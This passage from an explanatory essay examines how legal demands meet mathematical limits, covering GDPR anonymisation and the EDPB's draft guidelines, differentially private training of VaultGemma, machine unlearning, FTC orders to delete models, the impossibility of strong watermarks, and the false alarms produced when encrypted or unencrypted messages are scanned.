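Regulators who use flexible judgement also make mistakes. Altman and colleagues note that the French data protection authority certified a commercial tool as delivering "GDPR-level anonymity", and that Cohen and Nissim later showed it was vulnerable to reconstruction, the attack the Census Bureau had run on its own tables. An authority that relies on judgement needs a way to detect its mistakes, and a proof can provide one.

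Cohen and Nissim showed that nobody can conclude that k-anonymity prevents singling out without looking at how the publisher applied it and to what data. They did not address whether a given table is personal data. Altman and colleagues accept that some k-anonymous tables are safe in expert hands, but think that each needs its own argument. They also propose legal wording that would let policymakers set two numbers. The first is how often an attacker may succeed with a description that is rare in the population, for which they suggest between 0.1% and 1%. The second is how much the published output may raise the chance of success, for which they suggest 5% to 20%. Like epsilon, both numbers are choices about acceptable risk.

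### When one file has two legal answers

In 2017 the Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that handles failing banks, put Banco Popular Español into resolution, the EU's alternative to insolvency proceedings for banks. It invited shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should be compensated. It then replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. Only the SRB could link the codes to the names. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions' handling of personal data, found that the SRB should have told people that Deloitte would receive their comments.

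The EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case on September 4, 2025, in *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (CJEU, 2025). The judges held that personal opinions necessarily relate to the people who hold them, and that coded data are not always personal data for a recipient (summarised by the law firm Jones Day, 2025, in *CJEU Clarifies Scope of Personal Data in EDPS v SRB Decision*). But the duty to inform people arises when an organisation collects their data, and at that point the comments were personal data for the SRB. So the SRB lost on the duty to inform, although the judges agreed that the same comments could be anonymous to someone else.

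Legal anonymity therefore depends on who holds the data, while the guarantee of differential privacy is the same whoever reads the output and whatever they already know. Neither implies the other. The SRB's codes had no mathematical guarantee, but might still have made the comments anonymous to a recipient who had no way to identify anyone. The publisher of a table that is differentially private with an epsilon of 17 would still have to show that the likelihood of identification is insignificant.

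In an example from the EDPB's draft, a media company wants to share data with a public authority that could identify people only by using information on the company's own servers. Breaking into those servers is illegal and the authority obeys the law, so the data are anonymous for the authority. But the company's security is out of date, and hackers could intercept the data and break into the servers, so the same data are personal for them. The company decides to upgrade its network security and test again, so the data could become anonymous even though no entry has changed.

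In November 2025 the European Commission proposed, in its Digital Omnibus package, to write the relative approach into the GDPR's definition of personal data. Under the proposal, information would not become personal data for its holder merely because a later recipient could identify someone. In February 2026 the EDPB and the EDPS urged legislators to reject the change, which they regarded as narrowing the law. In contrast to the Commission's proposal, the EDPB's July draft treats data as personal for the holder as well if the holder is reasonably likely to pass them to someone who may be able to identify the people in them.

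### What replaces the 2014 opinion

The EDPB adopted its draft guidelines on anonymisation on July 7, 2026, and planned to take comments until October 30. *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation*, by the law firm Sidley (2026), reports that the final version will replace Opinion 05/2014. The draft's three criteria are No Record Isolation, No Linkage and No Inference. Data that meet all three are anonymous, while data that fail one need further analysis and may still be anonymous.

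The first criterion partly repeats the mistake of 2014. Data meet it if they contain no unique combination of attributes that relates to a single person, and the EDPB writes that assessors can generally test this on "the given data on its own". A k-anonymous table can pass because its rows match, regardless of what the process that produced it revealed.

The third criterion should cover some cases that the first does not, because it includes inferences that use knowledge of the anonymisation process. Altman and colleagues give a deliberately crude example in which a publisher sorts 50 passport numbers into groups of ten and releases the lowest and highest number in each group. No row is unique, so the table meets the first criterion, but anyone who knows how the publisher made the ranges can identify ten real passport numbers.

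The EDPB also suggests a way to check whether an inference depends on a person's own data. An assessor can produce the output with and without that person's records. If the inference works equally well both times, it comes from facts about the population and is not a breach. In the EDPB's example, a bank learns from old loans that people with certain attributes tend to default, and applies this to a new applicant who was not in the data. The applicant may be harmed, much as Dwork and Roth's smoker pays a higher premium because of a study, but the loan data can still be anonymous.

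Differential privacy makes the same comparison but sets a numerical limit on the difference. The EDPB asks whether the person's records lead to a "significantly different" belief, and leaves assessors to decide what is significant. That makes the test usable for data without a mathematical guarantee, but two competent assessors could reach different answers about the same file.

Under the draft, organisations need not reassess data they judged anonymous under the 2014 opinion before the new guidelines appeared, though it recommends periodic checks as good practice. A dataset judged anonymous partly because k-anonymity was supposed to prevent singling out may therefore remain in circulation until its holder chooses to reassess it.

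## What do privacy and deletion guarantees for AI models cover?

European regulators wrote their anonymity criteria with tables in mind, but a language model consists of parameters, millions or billions of numbers that its developers adjust during training until it predicts text well. None of these numbers corresponds to any one person, yet researchers have repeatedly got models to reproduce passages from their training text, some of which contained personal details.

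### When is a model anonymous?

The Irish data protection authority asked its European counterparts whether a model trained on personal data always counts as anonymous. They answered no in the European Data Protection Board's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), because personal data can remain "absorbed" in the parameters. Each model therefore needs its own assessment. A model is anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood of extracting training data about people from its parameters or obtaining it through queries. This must hold for every person in the data, not just on average.

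The GDPR does not apply to running an anonymous model. If a developer trained a model unlawfully and then made it anonymous, the original breach should not affect its later use. If the model is not anonymous, in serious cases an authority can order the developer to erase it. Developers therefore have a strong reason to claim anonymity, but the regulators warn that a "mere assertion" is not enough.

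The EDPB's opinion lists evidence that an authority may consider, such as how the developer chose and filtered the data and whether it used "appropriate and effective" privacy techniques. Its only example of such a technique is differential privacy, and it does not mention epsilon or the unit of protection. An authority could ask for both, but the list does not suggest doing so. The opinion is more careful about testing, noting that a model's resistance to known attacks is evidence only about those attacks.

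### Training with differential privacy

In ordinary training, a program repeatedly takes a batch of examples, works out how to change the model's parameters to predict them better, and makes a small change in that direction. The standard method for private training alters this loop.

1. The program picks a batch of examples at random.
2. It computes a separate gradient for each example, meaning the change to the parameters that would most improve the prediction of that example.
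3. It clips the gradients by shrinking any that is longer than a fixed limit, *C*. An unusual example, such as a page with a rare name and phone number, might otherwise call for a very large change.
4. It adds up the clipped gradients, adds random noise in proportion to *C*, divides by the batch size and updates the parameters.
5. It repeats this many thousands of times, while an accounting program tracks the total privacy loss.

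Write θ for the parameters, *g* for an example's gradient, *B* for the batch size, η for the step size and σ for the amount of noise. Each update is then

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \frac{\eta}{B}\left(\sum_{i \in \text{batch}} \mathrm{clip}_C(g_i) + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 C^2 I)\right).$$

Clipping limits how much one example can contribute, and the noise hides a contribution of that size. Both steps are necessary. Without clipping, no fixed amount of noise would be sure to hide an extreme example.

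In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a language model with a billion parameters, trained in this way from the start. According to the technical report *VaultGemma* (2025), training took 100,000 updates with about 518,000 examples in each, and σ was 0.61. The noise in each sum does not depend on the batch size, so dividing by 518,000 instead of 1,000 leaves 518 times less noise in the average. Private training therefore needs huge batches, and Google used 2,048 specialised chips.

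The guarantee also depends on choosing examples at random. The training text contained 13 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words, split into about 12.7 billion sequences of 1,024 tokens. Each sequence went into about four updates on average. If an attacker knew which updates used a given sequence, the conversion formula from the census section would give an epsilon of about 27. Because the attacker does not know, Google could prove an epsilon of at most 2.0, with a delta of about one in ten billion.

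### What VaultGemma's guarantee covers

An epsilon of 2 means that adding one sequence to the training data can make any result at most 7.4 times as likely, plus delta. How much protection this gives depends on what the attacker wants. If a model trained without a certain passage would produce the passage's last 50 tokens once in a trillion attempts, a model trained with it could do so at most about once in 8.5 billion attempts, including delta. But if the attacker wants a yes-or-no answer that the model would otherwise give 10% of the time, the guarantee allows that rate to rise to 74%.

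In Google's announcement of VaultGemma, Sinha and McKenna (2025) write that if a fact appears in only one sequence, the model "essentially does not know that fact". This describes the protection for long strings well, but it is too strong for yes-or-no facts, at least in the worst case.

The guarantee applies to each 1,024-token sequence, or roughly 750 English words, not to a person or a document. Google split long documents into several sequences and packed short ones together. It also sampled some documents up to seven times, and the guarantee treats the copies as separate units. Epsilons add up, so a page that fills one sequence and appears seven times has an epsilon of up to 14, which permits a factor of 1.2 million, and its delta is also much larger. For someone whose address appears in 20 sequences, the sum is 40, which sets no useful limit.

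Sinha and McKenna acknowledge that the model can generally provide a fact that many sequences contain, and that protecting each user would be better when developers know which data belongs to which user.

Two tests show the difference the unit makes. Google took about a million samples of the training text, gave VaultGemma 50 tokens from each and checked whether it produced the next 50. It never did, while every earlier Gemma model without differential privacy had reproduced some of its training text. In 2026, Diwan, Wang and Alabi ran a similar test in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, using passages that appear at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of text. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them exactly, compared with 10.7% for Meta's Llama 3.2 model of similar size and 10.9% for a Gemma 2 model twice as large. With five attempts per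 passage, VaultGemma's rate rose to 9.8%.

Neither test contradicts the theorem. Most of Google's samples probably came from text that appeared once, which the guarantee covers, while Diwan and colleagues deliberately chose text that the guarantee covers poorly. In their 200 further queries, the model twice produced real people's personal information. They acknowledge that this does not prove the model memorised the information, because they could not check Google's training data.

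### "Trained with differential privacy"

A regulator who reads only that a model was "trained with differential privacy" cannot tell which data the guarantee covers, what unit it protects or how strong the protection is. The table compares VaultGemma with two invented models, and all three developers could truthfully use that phrase.

| Model | Data covered | Unit | Epsilon | What the guarantee leaves exposed |
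|---|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma | All the training text | 1,024 tokens | 2 | Facts that appear in many sequences |
| A hospital's chatbot, built on an ordinary model and then trained privately on patients' letters | The letters | One patient | 8 | Everything in the original model's training data |
| A phone keyboard that suggests the next word | Users' messages | One message | 1 | Habits that show in hundreds of a user's messages |

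The hospital's case is the easiest to misread, because the phrase is true of the most sensitive data. Developers commonly start with a model trained on web text without differential privacy and apply it only in the final stage of training. That stage does not erase anything the model has already memorised, and Google warns in its technical report that calling such a model "private" can create a "false sense of security". VaultGemma has a much smaller gap of the same kind, because Google reused a tokenizer (the program that divides text into tokens) whose vocabulary it had built without differential privacy.

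Google's marketing is less careful than its research. Google DeepMind's VaultGemma product page gives the epsilon, delta and unit correctly, but also advertises that the model "helps ensure privacy compliance". No European rule treats an epsilon of 2 per 1,024-token sequence as compliance, and the EDPB's test concerns each person, not each sequence. The technology site SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that VaultGemma makes differential privacy possible "without any performance hit", which Google's own results contradict.

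### Does the protection cost too much?

On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, VaultGemma answered 11% of questions correctly, compared with 40% for Gemma 3, a model of the same size without differential privacy. The gap was smaller on most other tests, and Google says VaultGemma is roughly as useful overall as ordinary models from about five years earlier. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) measured how much of what the models wrote was factually correct. On science topics, VaultGemma scored 39.5%, Gemma 3 scored 50.4%, and GPT-2, from 2019, scored 39.1%. Gemma 3 has a newer design than VaultGemma, so privacy may not explain the whole gap.

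Training a model with a privacy guarantee most reduces its knowledge of rarely mentioned facts, and better engineering cannot fully prevent this. An obscure historical fact and a stranger's medical history may each appear on a single web page, and the training procedure cannot distinguish the one the public would want the model to learn.

Domingo-Ferrer, a computer scientist who specialises in data privacy, thinks this sacrifice is often unnecessary. In *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025), he argues that EU regulation treats releasing a model as about as risky as releasing its training data, although someone who has only the model must first attack it to learn about the data. He examines the main kinds of attack and finds most of them weaker than the research literature suggests.

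- In a membership inference attack, the attacker tries to learn whether someone's record was in the training data. Suppose Alice finds that a record matching her neighbour Neil was there. Unless the data cover the whole population, the record could belong to someone else with the same age, job and postcode. If the data do cover everyone, she learns nothing from his membership. Domingo-Ferrer also cites a review of attacks on classifiers in which no attack was reliable and affordable against an accurate model that had not overfitted, meaning that it had not learned its training examples too closely.
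- A property inference attack reveals something about the dataset as a whole, such as whether most of its photos show white men. This rarely reveals anything about one person.
- To reconstruct a record by guessing, an attacker must try every possible combination of values. If the record holds 64 bits of information or more, there are too many combinations to try.

These arguments are strongest for models trained on tables. Neil can deny that a row with his age and postcode is his, but he can't plausibly deny a paragraph that contains his name and phone number. An attacker also doesn't need to guess all 64 bits, since a language model may produce the text when given the beginning. Domingo-Ferrer acknowledges that researchers have extracted training data from language models and face recognition systems. He also accepts that just knowing someone is in the data can be revealing, for example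 if everyone in it has the same disease.

Domingo-Ferrer also overstates what European regulators assume. The EDPB's opinion accepts that a model can be anonymous and considers only the means that someone is reasonably likely to use. But its requirement that the risk be insignificant for every person is very demanding, and his evidence about typical attacks cannot show that a model meets it. In the census dispute, critics likewise pointed to the average person, while the bureau pointed to the people who stand out. A regulator who accepted Domingo-Ferrer's case would have to tolerate the exposure of a small number of people, which the current test does not allow.

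### What unlearning proves

Article 17 of the GDPR gives people the right, with exceptions, to have their personal data erased. Lawyers still dispute whether this right extends to a model trained on the data. Computer scientists have developed "machine unlearning" partly in case the right does extend to models, because retraining a large model after every request would be extremely expensive.

The formal definition resembles differential privacy. Marino, Kurmanji and Lane (2025), in *Bridge the Gaps between Machine Unlearning and AI Regulation*, compare two models. One is the result of applying an unlearning method *U* to the existing model *M*, and the other is the result of running the ordinary training procedure *A* on only the retained data, *D*<sub>r</sub>. The method satisfies the definition if, for every set *S* of possible models,

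$$\Pr[U(M) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D_r) \in S] + \delta,$$

and if the same holds with the two sides exchanged. When epsilon and delta are both zero, the unlearning is exact, and nobody could tell the result from a model that had never seen the data. Otherwise it is approximate, and the size of epsilon matters just as much as it does for differential privacy.

Products and policy papers use "unlearning" for much weaker methods too.

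| Method | What the developer does | What is guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining from scratch | Trains a new model without the data | The data had no influence on the new model |
| Exact unlearning | Retrains only the affected parts of a model designed for this | The same as retraining |
| Approximate unlearning with a proof | Adjusts the existing parameters | The model is close to a retrained one, if the proof's assumptions hold |
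| Adjustment without a proof | Trains the model further to avoid certain answers | Nothing, though tests may show that the answers are rarer |
| Output filter | Blocks certain answers before users see them | Nothing about the model, which does not change |

One exact method divides the data among several smaller models and combines their answers, so a deletion requires retraining only one of them. The developer has to set this up before training, so it cannot help with most large models already in use. Nearly all approximate methods with proofs are for classifiers, which choose from a fixed set of answers, and they do not carry over easily to models that generate text or images. Marino and colleagues add that for large models, it is impractical to measure how close the unlearned model is to a retrained one. Researchers check accuracy or run attacks instead, so most claims of successful unlearning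 are based on those tests.

Approximate unlearning can also harm privacy. Removing some people's data can expose others whose data remain. If a method overdoes the removal, the model's unusually poor performance on a record can reveal that the record was once in the training data.

### Removing data does not prevent similar outputs

Even exact unlearning may disappoint a lawmaker, because it concerns which data a model learned from, not what the model will produce. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024), a paper by computer scientists and lawyers, illustrates this with an image generator called CommonCanvas. Its developers trained it only on images with Creative Commons licences, so the training data contained no unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse. When asked for Mickey Mouse, it still draws a recognisable version, because the licensed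 images include people's holiday photos from places such as Disney World.

A model may still reveal personal data after its deletion. A developer might remove every record about a patient and retrain the model from scratch. A user could then enter the patient's age, address and other public details, and the model could infer an illness from what it had learned about similar people. A model could also produce a deleted phone number, because it has learned the format of phone numbers.

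Removing more data does not solve this, because nobody can say where to stop. A developer removing one person's photos must decide whether to also remove family pictures and crowd scenes with that person in the background. Removing a concept such as Spiderman could mean removing comic books, spiders and everything red and blue.

Filters can block a model's answer, but the data's influence remains in the model, so a filter alone would probably not satisfy a law that requires removal. A filter must also recognise what it blocks, so the company may have to keep a person's phone number to stop the model from revealing it.

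Bogen and colleagues accept that removing a person's data from a model may be a sufficient remedy when the complaint is that a company used it without consent, even if the model can still make inferences about that person from other people's data. The mismatch arises when a law requires that a model no longer produce something and the company responds with proof that it deleted something. Bogen and colleagues recommend that policymakers treat unlearning as a reasonable best effort and not expect it to achieve full compliance.

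### Unlearning and the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 does not mention unlearning, but Marino and colleagues find that unlearning might help companies meet six of the Act's requirements: improving accuracy, reducing bias, resisting attacks that extract confidential data, resisting data poisoning (planting harmful training examples), reducing other risks from generated content, and respecting copyright.

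Each use needs different evidence. A company that wants to make a medical system more accurate by removing mislabelled scans only needs to show that accuracy improved, without any privacy guarantee. It may struggle to find all the mislabelled scans, and some studies suggest that removing only part of the bad data can make a model worse. A company defending against extraction attacks needs a privacy guarantee and must check that unlearning some records has not exposed others.

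The Act also requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy and any remaining risk to be "acceptable", but it doesn't define either term with a number that a proof could use. Marino and colleagues also think that unlearning cannot fix a breach of the Act's rules on training data, because those rules apply to the dataset. They ask lawmakers or courts to settle this, and to decide whether a company that repairs its dataset must also remove the bad data's influence from models it has already trained.

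### Orders to delete models

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) avoided these difficulties by ordering companies to delete whole models. Its 2021 settlement with Everalbum, a photo app that had trained face recognition software on users' pictures, gave the company 90 days to destroy "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part using" the improperly obtained data. According to the law firm Mintz (2024), the company, by then called Paravision, confirmed in January 2022 that it had done so.

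An order to delete a model needs no theorem, epsilon or similarity test, because a deleted model cannot reveal anything. Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, lists similar orders against Weight Watchers, Ring, Edmodo, Rite Aid and Avast between 2022 and 2024, and notes that courts have hardly used the remedy outside FTC settlements.

Deleting a model can be excessive, because it also destroys what the model learned from lawful data. *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement*, a law article, argues that deletion can undermine the principles it is meant to promote. It suggests that regulators first ask whether deletion addresses the actual harm and how it would affect everyone who builds on the model. European authorities have to consider similar points, since the EDPB's opinion requires that erasing a model be proportionate and allows for retraining as an alternative.

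American practice has since become more lenient. On March 30, 2026, the FTC settled with the dating app OkCupid and its affiliate Match Group Americas over allegations that OkCupid had given an outside company nearly three million users' photos, contrary to its privacy policy. The settlement forbids the companies from misrepresenting their privacy practices but does not require them to delete anything. *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* (Hughes and Whitford, 2026) reports that on the same day FTC commissioner Mark Meador told a conference that people regard deleting data and algorithms as among "the more extreme measures". He added that all options remained available.

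Clarifai, a facial recognition company, received the OkCupid photos in 2014. The FTC did not accuse it of wrongdoing. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* reports that on April 7, 2026, the company certified to the FTC that it had deleted the photos. Clarifai also said it had deleted the models it had trained on them. By then it had held the photos for more than eleven years, and deleting a model cannot undo anything people did with it in the meantime.

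## What happens when a law asks for something mathematics rules out?

A company can comply with a regulator's order to delete a model. Some other legal demands combine properties that no method can have together, and mathematicians can sometimes prove this. They assume that a method has all the properties and show that this leads to a contradiction. Such a proof, called an impossibility result, unlike a long record of failed attempts, also rules out methods that nobody has invented yet.

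An impossibility proof holds only under its assumptions. Ferdinand von Lindemann's 1882 proof about π showed that nobody can draw a square with exactly the area of a given circle using only a compass and an unmarked ruler. Someone who is also allowed to roll the circle along the ruler can do it. In 1897 Indiana's House of Representatives voted 67 to 0 for a bill based on an amateur's claim to have squared the circle. A mathematics professor who happened to be visiting the statehouse alerted the Senate, which shelved the bill.

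Tore Dalenius hoped for a database that reveals nothing about anyone. Researchers responded better to the proof that this is impossible. They dropped part of the demand and developed differential privacy to meet the rest. Politicians more often ignore an impossibility result and assume experts will solve the problem with enough time and pressure. People who dislike a rule tend to exaggerate the result, from "no method does this perfectly" to "nothing helps".

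### Permanent marks on AI output

A watermark on AI output is a hidden statistical pattern that the generating system puts in a text, image or recording, and that a matching detector can find. In *Watermarks in the Sand*, Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) call a watermark strong if nobody with realistic computing power can remove it without noticeably reducing the output's quality. A weak watermark survives only a specified set of changes, which includes at least copying and pasting.

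Zhang and colleagues prove that no strong watermark exists if an attacker can judge how well an output answers the request and can get from one good response to other, quite different ones. A useful detector must rarely flag unmarked work, so when a request has many good responses, only a small share can be marked. The attacker just needs to reach one of the others. Keeping the detector's key secret does not prevent this. They also removed the marks of every system they tried, for text and images, with little loss of quality.

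They argued in 2023 that both assumptions already held in several settings and would become easier to meet as models improved, and models have improved a great deal since. Specialists now shorten the result when writing for one another. *The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models* (2025), for example, describes earlier work as showing that robust watermarking "cannot be sustained indefinitely".

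The attacker in the theorem ends up with an equally good output, but not necessarily the same one, and this limit matters for regulation. An equally good output is enough for a student who wants an unmarked essay that earns the same grade, but it may not be enough for someone spreading a particular fake photograph. Zhang and colleagues think weak watermarks remain useful for tracing a particular text or image, keeping AI output out of training data, and making cheating and misinformation harder, though they say such marks "will not foil a determined attacker".

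Two laws that now require marks were written with stronger wording.

| | California | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Standard for the marks | "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, to the extent it is technically feasible" | "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible" |
| Content | Images, video and audio | Images, video, audio and text |
| In force | August 2, 2026 | August 2, 2026, or December 2, 2026 for systems already on the market |
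| Next date | January 1, 2027, when duties begin for platforms that host AI systems | February 2, 2027, when companies that signed the EU's code must make their watermark detection work together |

The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) requires disclosures to be "permanent" or "extraordinarily difficult" to remove, to the extent feasible. This standard covers both a visible label that users may choose to add and a hidden disclosure that companies must always include. The quoted words describe something close to a strong watermark, but the feasibility clause weakens the requirement by an unknown amount. If permanence is impossible, a company could argue that the clause excuses it from nearly everything, and a regulator could reply that the company must still use the best marks available. The statute does not settle which reading is right.

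People who summarise the law also tend to leave out the clause. An analysis for the California State Assembly described disclosures that "would be designed to be difficult to remove", which is a modest and achievable aim. AlgeriaTech's guide for companies, *A New Baseline for Generative AI Disclosure*, states that the hidden disclosure "must be extraordinarily difficult to remove" and omits the clause. A business owner who read only the guide would think that the law demands what the theorem rules out, and a member of the public might think that companies had achieved it.

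Text is the hardest kind of content to mark. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, an early draft of the California bill would have required companies to offer tools that recognise their own AI-generated text. The disclosure duties that became law do not cover text.

The European Union kept text within the scope of Article 50 of the AI Act, and what the article requires in practice now depends on a code of practice. Signing the code is voluntary, but the article is binding, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The European Commission has judged the code adequate for showing compliance, and about 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July.

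The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) is based on the view that, in most cases, no single marking technique meets the article's four requirements. Signatories must therefore usually attach digitally signed metadata, a tamper-evident record that travels with the file, and also embed a watermark in the content. Free-form text cannot carry metadata, so the code accepts a watermark alone for it. Very short texts are exempt. The code notes that text watermarks are less reliable, and it lets companies restrict text detection to verified experts such as regulators, journalists and researchers.

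The code's approach to robustness comes close to Zhang and colleagues' distinction between strong and weak marks, though it does not use their terms. It lists everyday changes that marks must survive, such as compression, cropping and screenshots. For deliberate attacks, it mainly requires companies to choose plausible threats and measure how well their marks hold up. It also requires testing before release and regularly afterwards. Some of the listed changes to text are so drastic that a mark which survived them all would be nearly strong, so the qualifier "to the extent technically feasible" still matters. Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act — Commission Confirms Transparency Code of Practice as Adequate* (2026), a law firm's briefing, notes that the Commission's final guidelines leave this difficulty unresolved, especially for text. The guidelines do make clear that cost alone is no excuse.

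Companies have begun to comply anyway. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* that Anthropic has described how it will mark the text its Claude models write.

A sound law could have specified which changes a mark must survive, what share of marked items a detector must still recognise after those changes, and what share of unmarked items it may wrongly flag. California's standard specifies none of these. The European code lists the changes but asks for "low error rates" without giving a figure.

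Either law could also have addressed the opposite error of treating unmarked content as genuine. TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative* explains that a company's detection tool in California has to recognise only output from that company's own system. If the tool finds no mark, a person or another company's system may have made the picture, or someone may have removed the mark. Requiring detectors to report "no mark found", and never "made by a human", would add almost no burden.

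### Access to messages that only two people can read

With end-to-end encryption, only the sender's and recipient's devices hold the keys to a message, so the company that carries it cannot read it. Under the usual definition of secure encryption, the scrambled message reveals nothing about its contents, except perhaps its length, to anyone without a key. A company that can tell which scrambled messages contain illegal images has learned something about their contents, so no engineer can give it that ability while meeting the definition.

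In July 2017 Australia's prime minister, Malcolm Turnbull, was promoting a law to make technology companies help the police read encrypted messages. A journalist asked whether the laws of mathematics would override it. Turnbull called those laws commendable, but said "the only law that applies in Australia is the law of Australia". The remark became a standard example of a politician ignoring mathematics.

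His critics often overstated their case too. No theorem rules out a messaging service that gives the police a key. A service can encrypt each message for three readers as easily as for two. The main objections are practical. Criminals or foreign spies might steal the key, a government might misuse it, and suspects might move to software from elsewhere. These objections are strong, but they rest on experience with security failures and on judgements about governments. Parliament can outlaw messaging in which only the participants hold keys, but it cannot keep such messaging and also give the police access to it.

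The Australian law passed in 2018 recognised some of this. It forbids the government from requiring companies to build a "systemic weakness" into their products, but allows measures aimed at particular people. Lawyers and engineers have argued since then about how to distinguish the two.

In August 2023 Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, made a claim that was harder to refute when she said that technology was in development to allow both encryption and access to child abuse material. She was defending the Online Safety Bill, which became law that October and lets the regulator, Ofcom, require services to use "accredited technology" to find such material, including in private messages. The technology usually proposed is software that checks a picture on the phone before the phone encrypts it.

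With that software, the encryption algorithm keeps all its proven properties. But those proofs cover only the algorithm, and users care about the whole system, which now reports on some of what they send. A minister can therefore truthfully call scanning compatible with encryption even though messages are no longer private between two people. In September 2023, as the bill neared its final stages, the minister Lord Parkinson told the House of Lords that Ofcom could issue a notice only where this was "technically feasible" and the technology met minimum standards of accuracy. Signal, a messaging service that had threatened to leave Britain, welcomed the statement. Donelan then said that the policy had not changed. Both responses were possible because the clause leaves open who decides what is feasible, and by what test.

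Apple faced the same choice with stored files. After Britain reportedly ordered it in early 2025 to provide access to encrypted cloud backups, the company stopped offering its strongest encryption to users in the United Kingdom.

The European Commission's 2022 proposal on child sexual abuse, known as Chat Control, would have allowed authorities to order scanning on encrypted services too. It described end-to-end encryption as an important tool but left companies to choose the scanning technology. Companies would have had to work out how to scan while preserving encryption, a problem the legislators had not solved.

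The proposal has since become narrower.

- In November 2025 the Council, which represents national governments, dropped the explicit duty to scan all private messages, according to a campaigner's account quoted by Tsai (2025), in *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate*.
- On July 9, 2026 Euronews' *EU Parliament excludes end-to-end chats from message-scanning regime* (2026) reported that the Parliament wanted such chats left out of the temporary rules.
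- Those temporary rules, adopted later in July, let companies scan unencrypted messages voluntarily until April 3, 2028.
- In late September talks on permanent rules ended without agreement, as Breyer (2026), in *Chat Control 2.0 Trilogue Update*, reports. Breyer is a former member of the European Parliament and a leading opponent of scanning.

*Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), by the community news site anoni.net, reports that negotiators have provisionally left end-to-end encrypted content out of the permanent law. They have not yet agreed whether voluntary scanning may look for new abuse images and for grooming, in which adults win children's trust to abuse them. They also disagree about whether scanning must have specific targets and a judge's approval. Their next session is on December 8.

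A sound law on encrypted messages would make the choice openly. It could protect end-to-end encryption and fund other kinds of investigation, such as acting on users' reports or searching a suspect's phone with a warrant. Or it could explicitly require phones to inspect messages before sending them, so that legislators would vote on that requirement.

### A million false alarms

Exempting encrypted messages does not end the dispute, because scanning unencrypted ones can produce far more false alarms than correct ones. Suppose a scanner checks a billion images, of which 1,000 are illegal. It flags all 1,000, but it also wrongly flags 0.1% of the lawful images, or about a million. Only about one in a thousand flagged images is illegal, even though the scanner classifies 99.9% of all the images correctly.

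The scanner works as well as its makers claimed, but illegal images are so rare here that even a small error rate on lawful images produces far more false alarms than correct ones. The proportion of images that are illegal is called the base rate. The table shows results for the same scanner on three collections, each containing 1,000 illegal images.

| Images scanned | Base rate | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
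|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1 in a million | 999,999 | 0.1% |
| 10 million | 1 in 10,000 | 9,999 | 9% |
| 100,000 | 1 in 100 | 99 | 91% |

Officials have several replies. In its impact assessment for the 2022 proposal, the Commission cited a classifier made by the American nonprofit Thorn. It could be set so that 99.9% of the images it flagged were abuse images, while it found 80% of all the abuse images in the test set. The 99.9% figure depends on what share of the test images were illegal, so it doesn't resolve the problem shown in the table. If half were illegal, the classifier wrongly flagged about 0.08% of the lawful ones. At those rates, in a billion images with 1,000 illegal ones, it would find 800 of them and raise about 800,000 false alarms, so only about 0.1% of the images it flagged would be abuse images.

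A better reply is that people would check the alarms. Under the 2022 proposal, a new EU centre would have filtered out plainly unfounded reports before passing the rest to the police. At ten seconds an image, a million alarms take about 2,800 hours to check, which is less than two years' work for one person. But those alarms come from only a billion images, and WhatsApp said in 2017 that its users sent 4.5 billion photos a day. Checking at that volume would occupy about 1,500 people working eight-hour days. Nearly all the pictures they looked at would be lawful, and the ones most likely to confuse a scanner include family photos of children and intimate photos of adults. The checks would protect people from wrongful police reports but would still expose their private pictures to strangers.

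Officials can also require several alarms before anyone reviews an account. Someone who sends 1,000 lawful photos a year has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm. If a company reviewed only accounts with five or more, the chance would fall to about 0.4%. In 2021, Apple planned to use a similar threshold for scanning photos bound for its cloud storage, but it later abandoned the scanning plan. But the calculation assumes that errors are independent of one another. A scanner that mistakes one bath-time photo for abuse will probably mistake the next one too, so the same parents would keep crossing the threshold.

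The officials' strongest reply is about images that the police already know. Software can compare a picture's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images, and the Commission's assessment cites an estimate that the most common tool, PhotoDNA, raises one false alarm in 50 billion comparisons. Even if the true rate is a thousand times higher, scanning a billion images would produce about 20 false alarms. Critics who use the figure of a million false alarms against this kind of scanning are misapplying it, because it comes from software that tries to recognise new images or grooming, which the negotiators are still arguing over.

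The table also bears on the other open issue between the Council and the Parliament, which Meister (2026), in *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase*, describes as whether services may scan all users voluntarily or must scan suspected users. Scanning only suspects raises the base rate, which moves the scanner from the top row of the table towards the bottom one. It would also miss anyone whom the police don't yet suspect. Legislators have to decide how much that matters, since it can't be calculated.

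The 2022 proposal required scanning technology to limit errors "to the maximum extent possible". A sound law could instead set a minimum share of alarms that must be correct in actual use, with separate minimums for known images, new images and grooming. Companies would have to publish the results and stop any kind of scanning that fell below its minimum.

### Two meanings of a fair score

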